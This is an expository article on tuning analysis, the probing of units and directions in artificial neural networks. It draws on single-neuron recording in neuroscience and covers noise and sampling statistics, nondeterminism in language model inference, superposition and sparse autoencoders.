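# Finding what units in artificial neural networks respond to, by repeated probing

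## What a tuning analysis asks, and where the method comes from

A tuning analysis is an experiment to find which property of the input drives the response of one element in a neural network. The experimenter shows the network many chosen inputs, records how strongly the element responds to each, and infers the property from the record. Artificial networks need such experiments because nobody specifies what each element should respond to. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, describe the usual procedure, in which the connections start at random values and a training algorithm gradually adjusts them to reduce the errors of the whole network. What each element comes to respond to is a by-product of this training, so it has to be found by testing. The method comes largely from physiologists, who faced the same problem with brain cells decades earlier.

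### Recording from one neuron

Neurons send signals over long distances as brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike is a swing of roughly 100 millivolts across the cell's membrane that lasts about a thousandth of a second (Dayan and Abbott, 2000, *Theoretical Neuroscience*). In single-unit recording, the experimenter places a fine electrode close to one neuron, usually without piercing it. (The "unit" here is the neuron, whereas in an artificial network it is one element of a layer.) Outside the cell, the spike measures only about 0.1 millivolts, but that is enough to count spikes while an animal looks at a picture or hears a sound. The response is the number of spikes per second, or firing rate. The same stimulus rarely produces the same spikes twice, and Dayan and Abbott list changes in arousal and attention and random processes within the cell among the causes. The experimenter therefore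 repeats each stimulus and takes the mean response.

The best-known use of the technique began in 1958, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel started recording from the visual cortex of cats at Johns Hopkins. Their mentor, Stephen Kuffler, had mapped cells in the cat's retina with small spots of light. Light in a small disc excited a typical cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibited it, or the reverse. Hubel and Wiesel meant to map cortical cells the same way. As Hubel (1981) recalled in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, the cells would not respond to spots, and after a month the two had little to show. Then they got an unusually stable recording, from a cell that lasted nine hours. For the first three or four hours they found nothing that made it respond. Then, as they pushed a glass slide with a dot glued to it into the apparatus to make a black spot, the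 cell fired in a rapid burst. It was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when that line lay within one narrow range of orientations.

Hubel and Wiesel had not planned to show the cell a line. Probing can only find preferences among the inputs presented, and here the right input was presented by accident. For months they worried that the result was an artifact of the optics. In Hubel's view, the convincing evidence came from cells recorded one after another along a single electrode track, which responded best to several different orientations. A flaw in the optics should have favored the same orientation in all of them.

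Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, reported the first full set of measurements, from 24 anesthetized cats. They recorded several hundred cells and studied 45 of them thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. One cell responded weakly to a 1° spot of light in the middle of the region the cell covered, and not at all to an 8° spot that filled the region. A vertical slit of light, 1° wide and 8° long, made the cell fire strongly, but the same slit laid horizontally had no effect. They proposed that light excited the cell in a vertical strip and inhibited it in the regions on both sides. A vertical slit fell along the strip, while a horizontal slit or a large spot also lit the inhibitory regions, so excitation and inhibition cancelled.

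Wurtz recorded from awake monkeys in the 1960s and found cells with the same kind of orientation preference that Hubel and Wiesel had found in anesthetized animals, which suggests that the anesthetic did not cause it. He had expected many differences, as he recalls in *Recounting the impact of Hubel and Wiesel* (2009).

A tuning curve quantifies such a preference by plotting the mean response against one controlled property of the stimulus. *New perspectives on the mechanisms for orientation selectivity* (Sompolinsky and Shapley, 1997) shows the curve of one cell in the cat's primary visual cortex, measured with drifting gratings, which are moving patterns of light and dark stripes. The cell fired fastest at 220°. (Angles beyond 180° distinguish the two directions in which a grating of one orientation can drift.) The response was half as large at 205° and 235°, and zero at about 190° and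 250°. Physiologists summarize the curve by its half-width at half-height, which is 15° for this cell and about 20° on average for cells of its type in the cat. Higher contrast raised the curve but left its width unchanged. A higher-contrast grating a few degrees off the best angle could therefore produce the same firing rate as a lower-contrast one at the best angle, so a single response does not identify the stimulus.

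### From neurons to units

A unit in an artificial network takes in a list of numbers and puts out one number, its activation, which is the counterpart of a firing rate. In the standard form that Yang and Wang give, written here for a single unit,

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The x's are the activations of the previous layer or, in the first layer, the input, such as the brightness of each pixel. The w's are the weights of the connections, b is a constant called the bias, and f is a nonlinear function. A common choice for f is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

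An invented example shows how the formula yields a tuning curve. Suppose the weighted sum is 10 for a line at the unit's best orientation and drops by 1 for every 5° of tilt. With a bias of zero, the activation falls to half its peak at 25° from the best orientation and to zero at 50°. With a bias of −4, the peak is 6, the half-width is 15°, and the activation reaches zero at 30°, much as in the cat's cell. In real neurons, the threshold for firing a spike similarly narrows the tuning curve. Carandini and Ferster (2000), in *Membrane Potential and Firing Rate in Cat Primary Visual Cortex*, measured the voltage inside the cells and the spikes they fired, and found average half-widths of 38° for the voltage and 23° for the spikes.

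The example does not match the cat's tuning curve in every respect. If doubling the contrast doubles the weighted sum in the example, the half-width grows from 15° to 20°, whereas the width of the cat's curve does not change with contrast. Sompolinsky and Shapley use this kind of mismatch to argue against the idea that a threshold on the input reaching the cortex from the eye can explain orientation tuning without circuits inside the cortex. A tuning curve records what drives a response, but several different mechanisms may fit it.

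The same experiments work on a combination of units. Write the activations of all the units in a layer as a list h = (h₁, h₂, …, hₙ). A direction is a second list of the same length, v, usually scaled to length one, and its activation is the projection

v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ.

If three units have activations 3, 0 and 4, and v is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the value along the direction v is 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A single unit is the special case in which v has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. The experimenter's work is much the same for a unit or a direction, because each input yields one number to record.

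Four more terms come from physiology. The receptive field of a neuron or unit is the part of the input, or the range of a variable such as pitch, to which it responds. Hubel and Wiesel had to map it by hand, spot by spot. In an image network, the wiring sets its maximum size in advance. If every unit takes input from a 3-by-3 patch of the previous layer, a second-layer unit can respond to at most a 5-by-5 patch of pixels. The preferred input is the input that produces the largest response. Selectivity is how much more strongly the unit responds to some inputs than to others, and invariance is the set of changes to an input that leave the response nearly the same.

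Selectivity and invariance usually occur together. *Understanding neurons using response geometry*, an essay on measuring both, gives the example of a vertical-edge detector, which should respond to vertical edges but not to edges at other angles, regardless of which side is dark. The essay also shows that a unit's preferred input doesn't determine how it responds to other inputs. If a unit applies its weighted sum and nonlinearity directly to the pixels, adding a pattern perpendicular to its preferred image (one where the pixel-by-pixel products of the two sum to zero) leaves its activation unchanged, even if the pattern is noise that hides the edge from a human viewer. Another unit with the same preferred image may lose its response as the noise increases, so the preferred image alone can't distinguish the two units.

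Testing every possible input would show what a unit responds to, but there are far too many to test. There are about 10³⁰ possible images of 10 by 10 pixels with each pixel either black or white, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Every tuning analysis therefore uses a sample of inputs, and its value depends on how well the experimenter chose them.

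Here, "probing" means presenting inputs and recording responses. Machine-learning researchers also use "probe" to mean a probe classifier, a simple model that they train to read a named property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the activity of a whole layer. Dayan and Abbott, writing about brains, distinguish encoding, the map from stimulus to response, from decoding, the map from response back to stimulus. Probing as used here studies encoding, while a probe classifier is a decoder. If the classifier succeeds, the property is readable from the layer, but no single unit need be tuned to it, and the rest of the network may never use it. The two methods can be combined, because the weights of a linear probe classifier form a direction, and an experimenter can then measure what that direction responds to.

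### What "this unit detects X" may claim

Researchers often sum up a tuning analysis by saying that a unit detects something: curves (the subject of one unusually thorough study), dog snouts, past-tense verbs. The sentence can make any of these claims:

1. X reliably accompanies the unit's strong responses.
2. X causes those responses.
3. The unit responds to X in its many forms.
4. The unit responds to nothing else.
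5. The rest of the network uses the response.

Correlation is enough for claim 1. The experimenter runs a large collection of inputs through the network, sorts them by how strongly they activate the unit, and examines those at the top. Even if the hundred strongest responses all come from pictures with curves, the unit may not respond to thousands of other pictures with curves.

A claim about cause needs more than a record of what was present when a cell fired. In the cat experiment, the cell fired as a glass slide with a black dot was going into the apparatus, and an observer with only that record might well have called the cell a "dot detector". To test a supposed cause, one has to vary it and hold everything else fixed. Hubel and Wiesel did this by rotating a slit of fixed size and brightness about its center. The amount of light stayed the same, and the response appeared and disappeared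 as the orientation changed.

A unit that responds to X in its many forms is invariant to those variations, and each kind of variation needs its own test. Hubel describes two types of cortical cell that differ in their invariance to position. "Simple" cells respond much less when a line of the right orientation moves a little to one side, while "complex" cells respond about equally to such a line anywhere in the receptive field. Both types have a clear orientation tuning curve, but "detects vertical lines" fits the complex cell far better, because the simple cell responds to a vertical line in only one place.

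No experiment can fully establish that a unit responds to nothing other than X, because nobody can try every input. One clear exception refutes the claim, so it is useful to search widely for exceptions, including weak responses and inputs with no apparent connection to X. Such searches often succeed because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

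Recording a unit's responses cannot show that the rest of the network uses them. To test this, the experimenter has to remove or replace the unit's activity and look for a change downstream. Sompolinsky and Shapley describe an experiment in the cat's cortex in which Crook and colleagues silenced small patches of tissue and recorded from neurons 350 to 700 microns away. Silencing a patch with a very different preferred orientation substantially broadened the tuning of those neurons, so activity in the patch had been helping to keep it sharp. Each patch contained many cells, and the effect of a single cell in a brain, or a single unit in a network, may be too small to detect. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who argue for applying the methods of neuroscience to artificial networks, warn that the responses of individual neurons are often insufficient for understanding how a system computes.

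None of the later claims follows from the correlation, but a researcher who has tested only some of them can still report a sound result by saying which ones. An analysis that examines only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly can support the claim "when this unit fires strongly, X is usually present". Most readers take "the unit detects X" as a stronger claim.

The experimenter first chooses a unit or direction and records its responses to a large set of natural inputs, then measures tuning curves with controlled inputs and synthesizes an input that drives the response as high as possible. The experimenter uses these results to write a description, which has to predict the responses to inputs that weren't used to write it. Finally, the experimenter removes or replaces the activity to see whether the network's behavior changes.

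## What repeated probing makes possible, compared with recording from a brain

Most steps of a tuning analysis are easier in an artificial network than in a brain. The experimenter can record every unit, present as many inputs as the computer has time for, and come back to the same unit years later. Chris Olah, who studies the inside of artificial networks, listed these advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He knew little about neuroscience, he wrote, but was struck by how much easier his own job was. People who know both fields have drawn much the same contrast. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, set full access to a network against the "sparse, noisy and limited, non-stationary" measurements that neuroscientists get from brains. (Non-stationary means that the cell or the recording changes while the experiment is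 going on.)

### How many cells an experimenter can reach

Hubel and Wiesel studied their cells one at a time. Many laboratories now use Neuropixels, silicon probes thinner than a human hair with hundreds of recording sites along their length. The first version, from 2017, has 960 sites and can read 384 of them at once. In an early experiment, two of these probes recorded about 700 neurons in five areas of a mouse brain, according to IT之家's *比头发丝还细*, a Chinese news report based on a feature in *Nature*. Numbers in monkeys are lower. According to Tirin Moore, a neuroscientist at Stanford cited in the same report, researchers used to record about 20 monkey neurons on a good day, and his team now routinely records at least 100.

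Brain probes continue to improve. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) describes a probe for larger brains with 4,416 recording sites on a shank 45 millimeters long, although the experimenter still has to choose which 384 to read at a time. The probe in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (2026) can read four times as many sites at once.

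*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) combines recordings that 12 laboratories made with 699 probes in 139 mice. The recordings cover 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas, but that count includes many signals that the researchers could not confidently assign to a single cell. According to IT之家, 75,708 (12%) passed quality control as well-isolated single neurons, or about 108 per probe.

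Those neurons come from 139 different brains, and any one session leaves most of a brain unrecorded. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* uses mouse recordings from eight brain areas, but each session covered only four to six of them. Its model uses sessions from several animals to infer the activity in the missing areas. Two-photon imaging, another recording method, films active neurons through a microscope. It covers the upper part of the cortex in fine detail, but it is too slow to show individual spikes and works poorly deeper down. Functional MRI covers the whole brain but can't resolve single cells.

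A computer has to calculate every activation in a network to produce the output, so recording them all requires little more than storage. Olah notes that researchers often have the responses of every unit in a network to millions of images. In a small image network, they can study each unit by hand. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same weights at every position. A vertical-edge detector for the top left corner is therefore an exact copy of the one for the bottom right, so studying one covers both. Olah estimates that this often reduces the number of distinct units in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. He estimates that early vision in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, has about 1,000 distinct units, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex.

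This comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because the cortex also repeats similar detectors across the visual field, and the figure of 150 million includes all the repeats. But those detectors developed separately, so a physiologist can't assume that any two are identical. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in a text, but the large ones still have millions of distinct units, too many for anyone to study by hand.

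### Which cells get into the sample

An electrode detects a cell only through its spikes, so a cell that stays silent during the experiment never appears in the data. Experimenters also tend to spend their limited time on the cells that respond well. Hubel and Wiesel, for instance, studied only 45 of their several hundred cells thoroughly. Wang and Ponce, in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), recorded from electrodes implanted in three visual areas of macaques and picked one visually responsive site each day.

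Selection of this kind can give a distorted view of the whole population of cells. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 cells are within reach of an electrode. Forty fire enough for the experimenter to notice them, 30 of those respond to the test images, and 24 of those 30 have a clear orientation preference. A paper about the responsive cells would report that 80% are tuned to orientation, though the experiment showed this for only 24% of the cells near the electrode.

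Barrett and colleagues argue that neuroscience concentrated on clearly tuned neurons partly because recording was difficult. They write that later studies found such neurons to be relatively uncommon, and that neurons with ambiguous tuning often carried a lot of information about the animal's task. An experimenter studying a network can avoid this bias by examining all the units or a random sample, but it returns if they write up only the units with an obvious theme.

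An electrode can also pick up spikes from several nearby neurons at once. Most of the signals that Wang and Ponce used were of this kind, called multi-unit. They graded each signal from 1 to 5 by how confident they were that it came from one cell. Mixed signals make it harder to show that a single cell responds to unrelated things. If a recording site responds to both centipedes and trucks, one neuron may respond to both, or two neighboring neurons may respond to one each. This ambiguity doesn't arise in a network, because each activation belongs to exactly one unit.

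### What noise costs

The number of spikes a neuron fires varies from one showing of an image to the next. Physiologists often model this number with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Suppose that one image evokes 3 spikes on average and another evokes 4. Wang and Ponce counted spikes from 50 to 200 milliseconds after each image appeared, so these means would correspond to 20 and about 27 spikes per second. If the counts are Poisson and the experimenter shows each image once, the second image evokes more spikes only 57% of the time. The two tie about 14% of the time, and the first image evokes more about 28% of the time.

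Averaging over repeated showings reduces the noise, but slowly. After n showings of each image, the difference between the two averages has a variance of (3 + 4)/n, so its standard error is √(7/n). In a test at the 5% significance level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. The true difference is 1 spike, which gives

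n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 7 ≈ 55 showings of each image.

Wang and Ponce showed each image for 100 milliseconds, followed by a gap of 150 milliseconds. At that pace, 55 showings of 1,000 images take about 3.8 hours. The time needed depends heavily on the difference between the mean spike counts. Distinguishing means of 3 and 6 spikes takes 8 showings of each image, or about half an hour in total, while distinguishing means of 3 and 3.5 takes 204 showings, or 14 hours. These times exclude breaks. The monkeys saw only three to five images per trial and had to keep their eyes on a small target, for which they received drops of fluid.

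Fifty-five showings are enough for a single comparison planned in advance. But 1,000 images form 499,500 pairs, and at the 5% level about 25,000 pairs would appear to differ even if the cell responded identically to every image. A threshold strict enough to allow for that many comparisons requires about 270 showings of each image, or almost 19 hours in total.

Physiologists can save time by not repeating images. Wang and Ponce showed each image once and compared average responses across blocks of 25 to 40 different images to judge whether the response had risen. This works for finding a kind of image that drives the cell strongly, but it leaves the response to any particular image uncertain.

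Recording a brain's responses to 1.2 million images, roughly the number in the training set of the ImageNet photograph collection, would take about 83 hours without a break and give only one noisy count per image. A deterministic network needs only one pass per image, because a second pass would give the same result. At an assumed speed of 1,000 images per second, it would finish in 20 minutes, with a record for every unit. The experimenter can be as sure of a difference of 0.01 between two activations as of a difference of 10, but still has to decide whether such a small difference matters.

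### Short sessions, lost cells and drift

An experiment on a brain has to fit into the time the recording lasts. Hubel and Wiesel could record from any one cell for nine hours at most. Wang and Ponce ran 170 experiments and kept 154, after discarding sessions that were unstable or too short.

Responses can also change within a session, as the electrode shifts or the animal gets tired. Suppose a cell's response to every image falls from 4 spikes to 3 over a few hours. If the experimenter shows all the faces first and all the houses afterwards, the cell will seem to prefer faces. Experimenters usually prevent this by mixing the order. Wang and Ponce randomly interleaved the two sets of images they were comparing, so that a change in the recording or in the animal's state would affect both.

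Mixing the order doesn't help when an experiment continues on another day. Wang and Ponce left the electrodes in place in their monkeys and returned to some of the sites, recording at one of them nine times. Signals from the same site were somewhat correlated over time, but Wang and Ponce could not rigorously establish whether they came from the same neurons. If the tuning at a site differs from one day to another, the neuron may have changed, or the electrode may be picking up a different neuron. Newer probes have made it easier to follow the same neuron, and IT之家 reports that researchers have done so for months in some mouse experiments. The experimenter still loses the cell eventually because, as Olah points out, probes can't stay in indefinitely, animals die and human subjects leave.

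A network does not drift once its weights are fixed. The weights change during training, but a researcher can save copies at several stages and probe them side by side, which nobody can do with earlier states of a brain. Raghu and colleagues, whose work Barrett and colleagues review, compared saved copies and found that the layers near the input reached their final form much earlier in training than the later layers did.

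### Whether another laboratory can study the same unit

When a physiologist reports a neuron, other laboratories can look for similar neurons in other animals, but they can't examine that one. Olah and his collaborators call unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 a car detector, and anyone can download the network and test that claim on the same unit with new images. Olah says researchers now understand thousands of the network's units fairly well. Someone starting on a new unit can therefore look up what is known about the units connected to it.

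An experimenter can also see from a network's weights whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. A complete wiring diagram of a brain would show which neurons connect but, as Olah notes, not the sign or strength of those connections. The experimenter can switch off a unit with a line of code, while a physiologist might need optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons. The experimenter can also compute an image that strongly activates a unit, while physiologists who want such an image for a neuron sometimes have to design it using a network trained to imitate the neuron.

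Findings from one shared network may not hold for others. Even if everyone agrees about what unit 447 responds to, a second network of the same design that started from different random weights may not have an equivalent unit. In a study cited by Barrett and colleagues, Li and colleagues trained networks on the same task from different starting points. Groups of units in the different networks represented overlapping information, even where the individual units did not match. Something a single unit represents in one network may therefore be spread over several units in another. Physiologists can't study a single brain for decades, so they have to test their findings on many animals. A result that holds across 139 mice is much better evidence about mice in general than a result from InceptionV1 is about image classifiers in general.

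### When the same input gives different numbers

Large language models don't always give the same response to the same input. Computers round numbers, and the result depends on the order of the calculation. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A common explanation for the varying responses is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order.

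*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation mainly to a different cause, changes in batch size. The company found that a GPU could multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and get identical results. But a server that runs a language model processes many users' requests together in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control.

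To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the model always to choose the most probable next token (a word or a piece of one), so in principle all 1,000 answers should have been the same, but they got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further from there. When the engineers changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate speed test, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

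Hardware can have a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the batch size, or the number or version of GPUs, can significantly change a model's responses. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because a small early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

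Much of this divergence arises because the model's output becomes part of its next input. In a tuning analysis, the experimenter can avoid that feedback by supplying a fixed text and reading the activations. The remaining rounding differences are usually far smaller than the variation in spike counts, but they can matter when an activation lies close to a threshold, or when two laboratories try to reproduce each other's numbers exactly. An experimenter who runs a private copy of the model can prevent most of them by keeping the batch size, hardware and software the same.

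Many models are available only as online services, which usually return text and not activations, so people outside the company that runs the service can't carry out a tuning analysis on them. If the company withdraws a model, outsiders can't even repeat the tests they ran on its answers, much as a physiologist can't run more tests on a cell after losing it. The company's own staff can keep the old weights and continue probing.

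### Context and the number of possible inputs

A unit in a language model has an activation at each token, which depends on the preceding text as well as the token itself. For example, a hypothetical unit might have an activation of 6 at the word "bank" after a sentence about rivers and 0 after a sentence about loans. The mean is 3, which describes neither case.

To measure the average response to a word, the experimenter has to sample many contexts, and the calculation for spike counts applies again. If the mean activations for two words are 3 and 4, and activations vary across contexts as much as the spike counts varied across showings, telling the words apart takes about 55 contexts for each. But the variation across contexts is repeatable, so the experimenter can find out what causes it, for example by changing one word in the sentence about rivers and checking whether the activation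 changes. A physiologist can't return a brain to its exact state on an earlier trial.

Removing noise doesn't reduce the number of possible inputs either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens, far more than the about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, but even if only ten continuations make sense at each step, there are still 10 billion sensible sequences of ten tokens and 10¹⁰⁰ of a hundred.

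A large random sample can still support a limited claim. Suppose a researcher thinks that a unit responds only to cars, checks 1.2 million randomly chosen photographs and finds no exception. If a fraction p of all such photographs were exceptions, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p) raised to the power of 1.2 million. This chance is below 5% when p is above about 2.5 in a million, so exceptions are probably rarer than that among photographs of the same kind. This estimate doesn't apply to drawings or to images designed to make the unit respond.

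Better access has not led directly to understanding in either field. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers could measure everything in deep networks and still did not fully understand how the networks worked. They conclude that neuroscientists need better recording tools, better methods of analysis and, eventually, quantitative theories. Seven years later, Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote that a decade of larger and finer brain recordings had not produced a theory of how neural activity leads to intelligent behavior.

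## Choosing what to probe: units, directions or learned features

The experimenter first has to decide which number to record. A large language model calculates millions of numbers for every token it processes, and any weighted combination of them could also be plotted against the input. The experimenter has to choose a layer, a position in the image or text, a stage of the calculation inside the layer, and either one unit or a direction through many units.

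### Layer, position and stage of the calculation

A unit's layer limits what it can respond to. A second-layer unit with a receptive field of 5 by 5 pixels can't detect a face that fills half the picture, so someone looking for face detectors has to probe deeper layers. Since a convolutional network repeats each detector across the image, the experimenter can record the copy at the center and put every test stimulus there, or take the largest activation at any position. Taking the maximum detects the feature wherever it occurs but discards its location, so it can't be used to map a receptive field.

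In text, a unit has a separate activation at each token, so the experimenter has to choose which one to record. Suppose a unit has an activation of 6 at one word of a ten-word sentence and 0 at the others. Its average over the sentence is 0.6, the same as for a unit with an activation of 0.6 at every word. But averages are convenient for comparing whole sentences. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, averaged over tokens but left out the first token of each sentence. In most of their models, activations at that token were orders of magnitude larger than at the others, which inflated the results.

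Most language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list twice, first through an attention step that brings in information from other tokens, and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron) that processes each token separately. In its simplest form, the MLP multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a nonlinearity to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get the output it adds to the stream.

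Recording before the nonlinearity is like recording a neuron's voltage, and recording after it is like counting spikes. A ReLU turns both −0.1 and −10 into zero, so only the earlier value shows how close the unit came to responding. The rest of the network receives the later value. The second matrix then mixes all the units together, and recording before or after this mixing makes a large difference. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of numbers inside Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that could account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. The set was about 100 times smaller when they used the values just before the second matrix than just after it.

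They suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. In a network with no such step, the individual units can be arbitrary. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the standard argument. If a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂, one can insert any rotation O and its inverse between them:

W₂W₁x = (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁x).

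The output is the same for every input, but each number in the middle is now a mixture of the old ones. With a nonlinearity between the two matrices, the output would generally change, because the nonlinearity affects the mixtures differently from the original numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks store features, describes a layer as having a "privileged basis" when something in the architecture makes its individual units special. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the idea with new activation functions that singled out directions other than the usual units. After training, the networks' activations clustered around the new directions rather than the units.

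### Polysemantic units and superposition

Even in a privileged basis, features often don't line up with units, and many units are polysemantic. This may be because a layer holds more features than it has units, an idea called the superposition hypothesis.

Suppose a layer has two units and the network has to represent three features: cars, cats and clocks. It could give cars the direction (1, 0), cats (0, 1) and clocks (0.6, 0.8). At strength 1, a car then activates only unit 1, a cat activates only unit 2, and a clock activates both, at 0.6 and 0.8. Someone probing the units would find that unit 1 responds to cars and clocks, and unit 2 responds to cats and clocks. Recording along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 1 for a clock, 0.8 for a cat and 0.6 for a car, so keeping only responses above 0.8 isolates the clock.

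Storing the third feature makes some activations ambiguous. A picture with a car at strength 0.6 and a cat at strength 0.8 produces the same activations as one with a clock at strength 1. But if cars and cats each appear in 1% of pictures, independently of each other, they appear together in only one picture in 10,000. A network can therefore store extra features with little ambiguity as long as each is rare.

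According to the Alignment Forum essay *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, neuroscientists discussed neurons with several unrelated preferences as early as the 1960s. They seem to have started measuring how common such neurons are only in the late 2000s. Their closest term for this property is mixed selectivity. De Varda and colleagues cite recordings from macaque frontal lobes, published in 2013, in which many neurons responded to several task variables at once and changed their tuning with context. They also cite neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that fire for one particular person or object across different formats, so the brain seems to have both mixed and highly selective neurons.

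He and colleagues list mixed selectivity and polysemanticity together as an issue that the two fields share. But superposition explains how a few units can represent many features, and mixed selectivity can have another use. Suppose a monkey must look left for red and right for green under one rule, and do the opposite under another. No weighted sum of a neuron that signals the color and a neuron that signals the rule can separate left from right. Adding a third neuron that fires only for red under the first rule makes this possible. A neuron may also appear mixed because the experimenter varied only a few properties and the neuron responds to a different one that they have in common. A unit may seem polysemantic for the same reason.

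### Directions learned by a sparse autoencoder

If features lie along directions that match no single unit, researchers have to find those directions. An experimenter looking for a particular feature can compute its direction from examples. *Toy Models of Superposition* mentions subtracting the list of numbers for "woman" from the list for "man" to get a gender direction. To search without choosing a feature first, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a large collection of the layer's activations.

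Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual form. The encoder takes the layer's activity, a list x of n numbers, and computes a longer list z of m numbers:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

The decoder tries to rebuild the original list from z:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer, and the corresponding entry of z gives its strength. Training minimizes the average of

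‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|).

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes large entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the main experiment of Korznikov and colleagues, x has 2,304 numbers and z has 73,728, of which around 80 to 320 are active at a time, depending on the setting.

In the example with two units, suppose the autoencoder has found the directions for cars, cats and clocks, and the layer's activations are (0.6, 0.8). A clock at strength 1 reproduces them exactly, and so does a car at 0.6 plus a cat at 0.8. The penalty favors the clock because its strength is 1, while the strengths of the car and cat add up to 1.4. This would be wrong if the picture contained a car and a cat, but such pictures are rare. This is how a sparse autoencoder is meant to replace two polysemantic units with three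 directions that each have one meaning.

In a popular variant called TopK, the encoder keeps only the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, usually with no penalty on the size of the entries. A feature's activation then also depends on the other features, so its tuning curve can drop to zero where k others respond more strongly, even if its own response before this step stays steady.

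### Whether single units deserve study

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that individual units in image networks seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of units, as *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* recounts. The comparison relied on people looking for a theme in the images that produced strong responses. People are good at finding themes, so it may have missed a real difference.

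A rotation test compares units with random directions without anyone having to find a theme. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) applied this test to copies of a small image classifier trained from different random starting weights. Units in one copy matched units in another significantly better than randomly rotated directions did, and the match declined gradually as the rotation increased. However, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* concluded that networks don't need one particular basis to reach the same accuracy.

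De Varda and colleagues ran the test on 12 language models from six families. They used the residual stream, where the units might be arbitrary because no nonlinearity acts on each number separately. They gave two models the same 627 sentences and recorded every unit's response to each sentence. For each unit in the target model, they used 60% of the sentences to find the source-model unit whose responses correlated with it most strongly. They then measured each pair's correlation on held-out sentences and averaged over all the target's units.

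Next, they replaced the source model's units with randomly rotated directions and repeated the matching. A rotation preserves the distances between all the sentences, so any method that uses only distances gives the same result before and after. If the units were arbitrary, the matching score would also stay the same. Instead, it fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25 on average, and it fell in all 12 pairs of models. The pairs are not fully independent, however, because they all include the same reference model and several of the other models are different sizes of one design.

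The same test on human brains used functional MRI recordings from people reading the sentences. Each target was a voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, drops of about 17% and 27%. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments. But a correlation of 0.07 accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in a voxel's response, so we can learn little from this result about what any particular unit does.

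Rotation also weakened the match between units and properties that people can name. The best unit's correlation fell by an average of 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word's meaning involves sight, hearing and the other senses, and by 0.018 for labels marking sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

De Varda and colleagues then used gradient descent to search for the rotation that gave the best match. It matched better than the original units for all 12 models on every target, in most cases by a much larger margin than the units had over random rotations. They therefore call the units "partially canonical". They report that in related work by Khosla and colleagues, units in image networks and neurons in sensory cortex come much closer to the best rotation.

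The advantage of units over random directions in the residual stream seems to come mostly from training. In pairs of models at five sizes, it was close to zero before training and about 0.014 after it. One possible cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so treats units differently from mixtures of them. A unit that carries more information about grammar than a random direction does may still respond to five other things, so this advantage doesn't make units monosemantic, meaning responsive to a single feature.

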